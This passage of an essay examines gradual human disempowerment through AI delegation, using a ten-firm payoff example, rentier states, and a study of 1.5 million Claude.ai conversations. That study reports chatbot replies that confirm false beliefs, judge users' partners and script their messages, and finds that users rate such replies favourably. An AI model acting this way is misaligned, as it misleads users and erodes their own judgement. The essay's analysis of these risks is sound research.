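The self-torturer could save himself with a good plan because he is the only person involved. In a collective trap, each participant can foresee exactly how it will end and still have reason to continue.

Suppose ten firms are each deciding whether to delegate their main decisions to AI. Each firm that delegates gains 3 units of profit but costs all ten firms, itself included, 0.5 units each, perhaps because delegation shrinks the pool of experienced staff they all recruit from. If *n* firms delegate, each of them ends up with 3 − 0.5*n*, and each of the others with −0.5*n*.

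| Firms that delegate | Result for each firm that delegates | Result for each firm that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 |
| 9 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| 10 | −2 | – |

A firm that delegates while the other nine do not gains 2.5. The last firm to hold out also gains 2.5 by delegating, because its result improves from −4.5 to −2. Delegating is the better choice whatever the others do, but when all ten have delegated, each is 2 worse off than at the start.

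The example also shows that the idea that everyone gains from each step is ambiguous. Each firm gains from its own step, but when the first firm gains 2.5, the other nine lose a total of 4.5. The ten firms together lose 2 every time one of them delegates. This is easy to miss early on because the firms that have delegated are making money and the losses are spread over everyone else.

With more firms, the harm from each step is harder to see. If there were 1,000 firms and each one's delegation lowered every firm's payoff by 0.005, they would all still end up at −2, but no firm would notice the damage from any single decision, including its own.

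A rule that stopped all ten firms from delegating would leave each of them 2 better off than if they all delegated. A voluntary promise would be fragile, since any firm could gain 2.5 by breaking it. But the rule would be a mistake if the shared cost were below 0.3 per firm, the break-even point. At 0.2, for example, universal delegation would leave each firm 1 better off. The example shows how such a trap would work, but nobody has measured the equivalent figure for AI, so it doesn't show that companies are in one.

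### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues think the shared loss could be very large, because it includes people's influence over the institutions they live under. They say people keep those institutions in line with their wishes partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. People also have influence without trying, because the economy and the state cannot run without their work and cooperation.

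Their example for the economy is a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas provide it mostly to earn money from customers, who get that money mainly by doing useful work themselves. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour. If AI did most of the work, the money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Strikes would also lose their force if employers could replace strikers with software.

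In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Workers who judged automation by their pay would approve of it until quite late. The change could then be harder to reverse because firms and students have little reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace soon.

The argument about states draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who held that European governments became more responsive because they needed their people. A ruler who wanted taxes and willing soldiers had to offer something in return, and a government that wanted a productive workforce had reason to build schools. Officials and police could also refuse orders. AI could supply the revenue and do the paperwork and much of the policing, and each change would remove a reason to keep citizens content.

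On this view, culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. But if AI systems could produce and spread an ideology, it might survive without healthy human followers.

Using one institution to make up for the failure of another can leave people dependent on the second. For example, if AI took people's wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then have to rely on the state to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden.

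The Seths' history fits this argument closely. The Company treated them well while it needed their credit and their knowledge of Bengal's revenue, but once it had its own sources of both, neither their wealth nor their past services protected them. However, the Seths were one family facing a foreign company. Whole populations have votes and courts, and anyone making the argument has to explain why these would stop working too.

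### States that live on oil

Some governments already depend less than others on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states because much of their income is rent from a natural resource, usually oil, rather than tax on what people earn. People who pay little tax tend to demand less of their government, which can use the oil money to keep the army and powerful families loyal.

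Citizens of a rentier state can be well off. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have given their citizens secure public jobs and generous services with no income tax, but those citizens cannot vote their rulers out. People who lost influence while gaining at every step would be in roughly the same position.

Norway and Botswana are important exceptions. Norway was an established democracy with strong unions and courts long before it found large oil reserves in 1969. It still taxes wages heavily, and saves much of its oil income in a national fund under rules that parliament sets. Botswana has relied on diamonds, but it has held regular elections since independence in 1966, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed throughout. The statistical evidence is also divided. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth made countries less democratic, but in 2011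 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that it generally did not.

Exceptions such as Norway suggest that good institutions can survive a government's new source of income if they are already in place when the money arrives, which is encouraging for today's democracies. But Norway still needs people to teach, serve in its army and collect its taxes. A government with very capable AI might not need people for any of this, and no oil state has been in that position.

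*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) urges governments to prepare by studying a token tax, a surcharge on the units of text that AI companies bill for. It argues that the tax must be in place before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax would help replace lost revenue, but a state that depended on it could start to resemble an oil state. The proposal reduces that danger by taxing only final consumption, not sales between businesses, so the government would still have an interest in people having money to spend.

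### What 1.5 million conversations show

All of this concerns whole societies over decades. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a much smaller kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot service, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment.

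The researchers define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so the researchers mainly rated "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation could lead to one of these results. For example, a chatbot could distort a user's beliefs about reality by confirming their belief that the secret services are stalking them. It may displace the user's own judgement by deciding whether their partner is a bad person, and the user's own actions by writing every message to that partner.

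A small Claude model first removed conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. In a check against human raters, more than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of severe counts as a match when the human chose moderate.

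Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations about software. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In about one conversation in 5,600, users seemed to have acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted. Some regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

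The most relevant finding for people who gain from every step is that users gave a higher share of thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to the average conversation. This comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Approval was also above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where they had acted against their values, but this is partly because the researchers often recognised such cases by the user's regret.

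A person can like a conversation that is bad for them, particularly if they don't notice the harm. A company that trained its models only to please users in the moment might make such conversations more common. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that its scores neither encouraged nor discouraged such conversations much.

The study does not show that AI leaves people worse off overall. It does not compare AI advice with human advice, and friends also call people's partners toxic and tell them what to text. The people who rate conversations may not be typical users. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the people choosing to give ratings had changed. The study also looks at each conversation separately,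 so it cannot show whether many small acts of reliance add up over the years. It provides even less evidence about whether citizens are losing influence over the state, which could happen even if their beliefs are accurate and their choices are their own.

### The case for delegating

Deferring to someone who decides better is often sensible. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better, by the reasons that already apply to them, when they follow it than when they decide for themselves. Patients follow surgeons' advice for this reason, and most savers do well not to pick their own shares. Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry. Few people would include insurance claims or tax returns among these.

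Sharma and colleagues also distinguish deference from disempowerment. They point out that a sailor with GPS who forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but no power that matters. If everyone insisted on controlling everything, society would be poor and nobody would have time to use their control.

The gains can be large, and refusing them harms people. Keeping human officials on disability claims to protect people's long-term influence puts the burden on applicants, many of whom already die waiting for a decision. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI in government could bring less crime, less petty corruption and better services.

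People may also keep their leverage without working. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly have no jobs and will never fight in a war, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Shareholders can receive a company's profits and replace its directors without working there. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, and pension funds or national funds like Norway's spread ownership widely, people could give up most of their work and still direct the economy.

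Pensioners are a good counterexample to the view that institutions value people only as workers. Kulveit and colleagues claim more broadly that institutions have reliably served people only because they could not run without human participation, which includes paying taxes and obeying the law as well as working. Pensioners' votes count in states that still rely on other people's work and consent, so we cannot infer from their example what votes would be worth in a state that relied on neither. Votes and shares are formal rights, like the Nawab's signature, and their value depends on whether anyone has to act on them. Ownership of AI companies is also much narrower than the right to vote. The hopeful outcome is possible, but it needs laws and funds that most countries have not yet created, and these would be easier to create while governments and companies still depend on people.

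### Telling harmless delegation from harmful

People's satisfaction with each step is a poor test of whether they end up better off. The self-torturer was satisfied every week, and Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that may have misled them. Asking people again months later, when they know how the advice turned out, would be more useful. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews and randomised trials, which could compare people who used an AI adviser with similar people who did not.

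For a company or an industry, the comparison has to cover everyone the decision affects. A study of one insurer could find higher profits even when all ten firms end up worse off. Researchers would have to compare the whole industry, including its customers and the people it no longer trains, with how things stood before any firm delegated.

People's influence needs to be measured separately from their income because it can fall while incomes rise. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These figures would measure how much people had delegated, but even extensive delegation could be harmless if the systems did what people wanted.

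A more direct test is whether outcomes change when people change their minds. Suppose a town lets AI draft its budget, and residents then elect a council that promised to spend more on buses and less on roads. If the next budget makes that shift, and the council could have rejected it and paid for another if it hadn't, the residents still control the decision and have delegated only the arithmetic. If the budget stays much the same after several such elections, and each council is told that the alternatives are impractical, the residents have lost influence even if the town's services are good. A single election would not settle the question, because some promises really are impractical, and the council would need advice from outside the system to know which ones.
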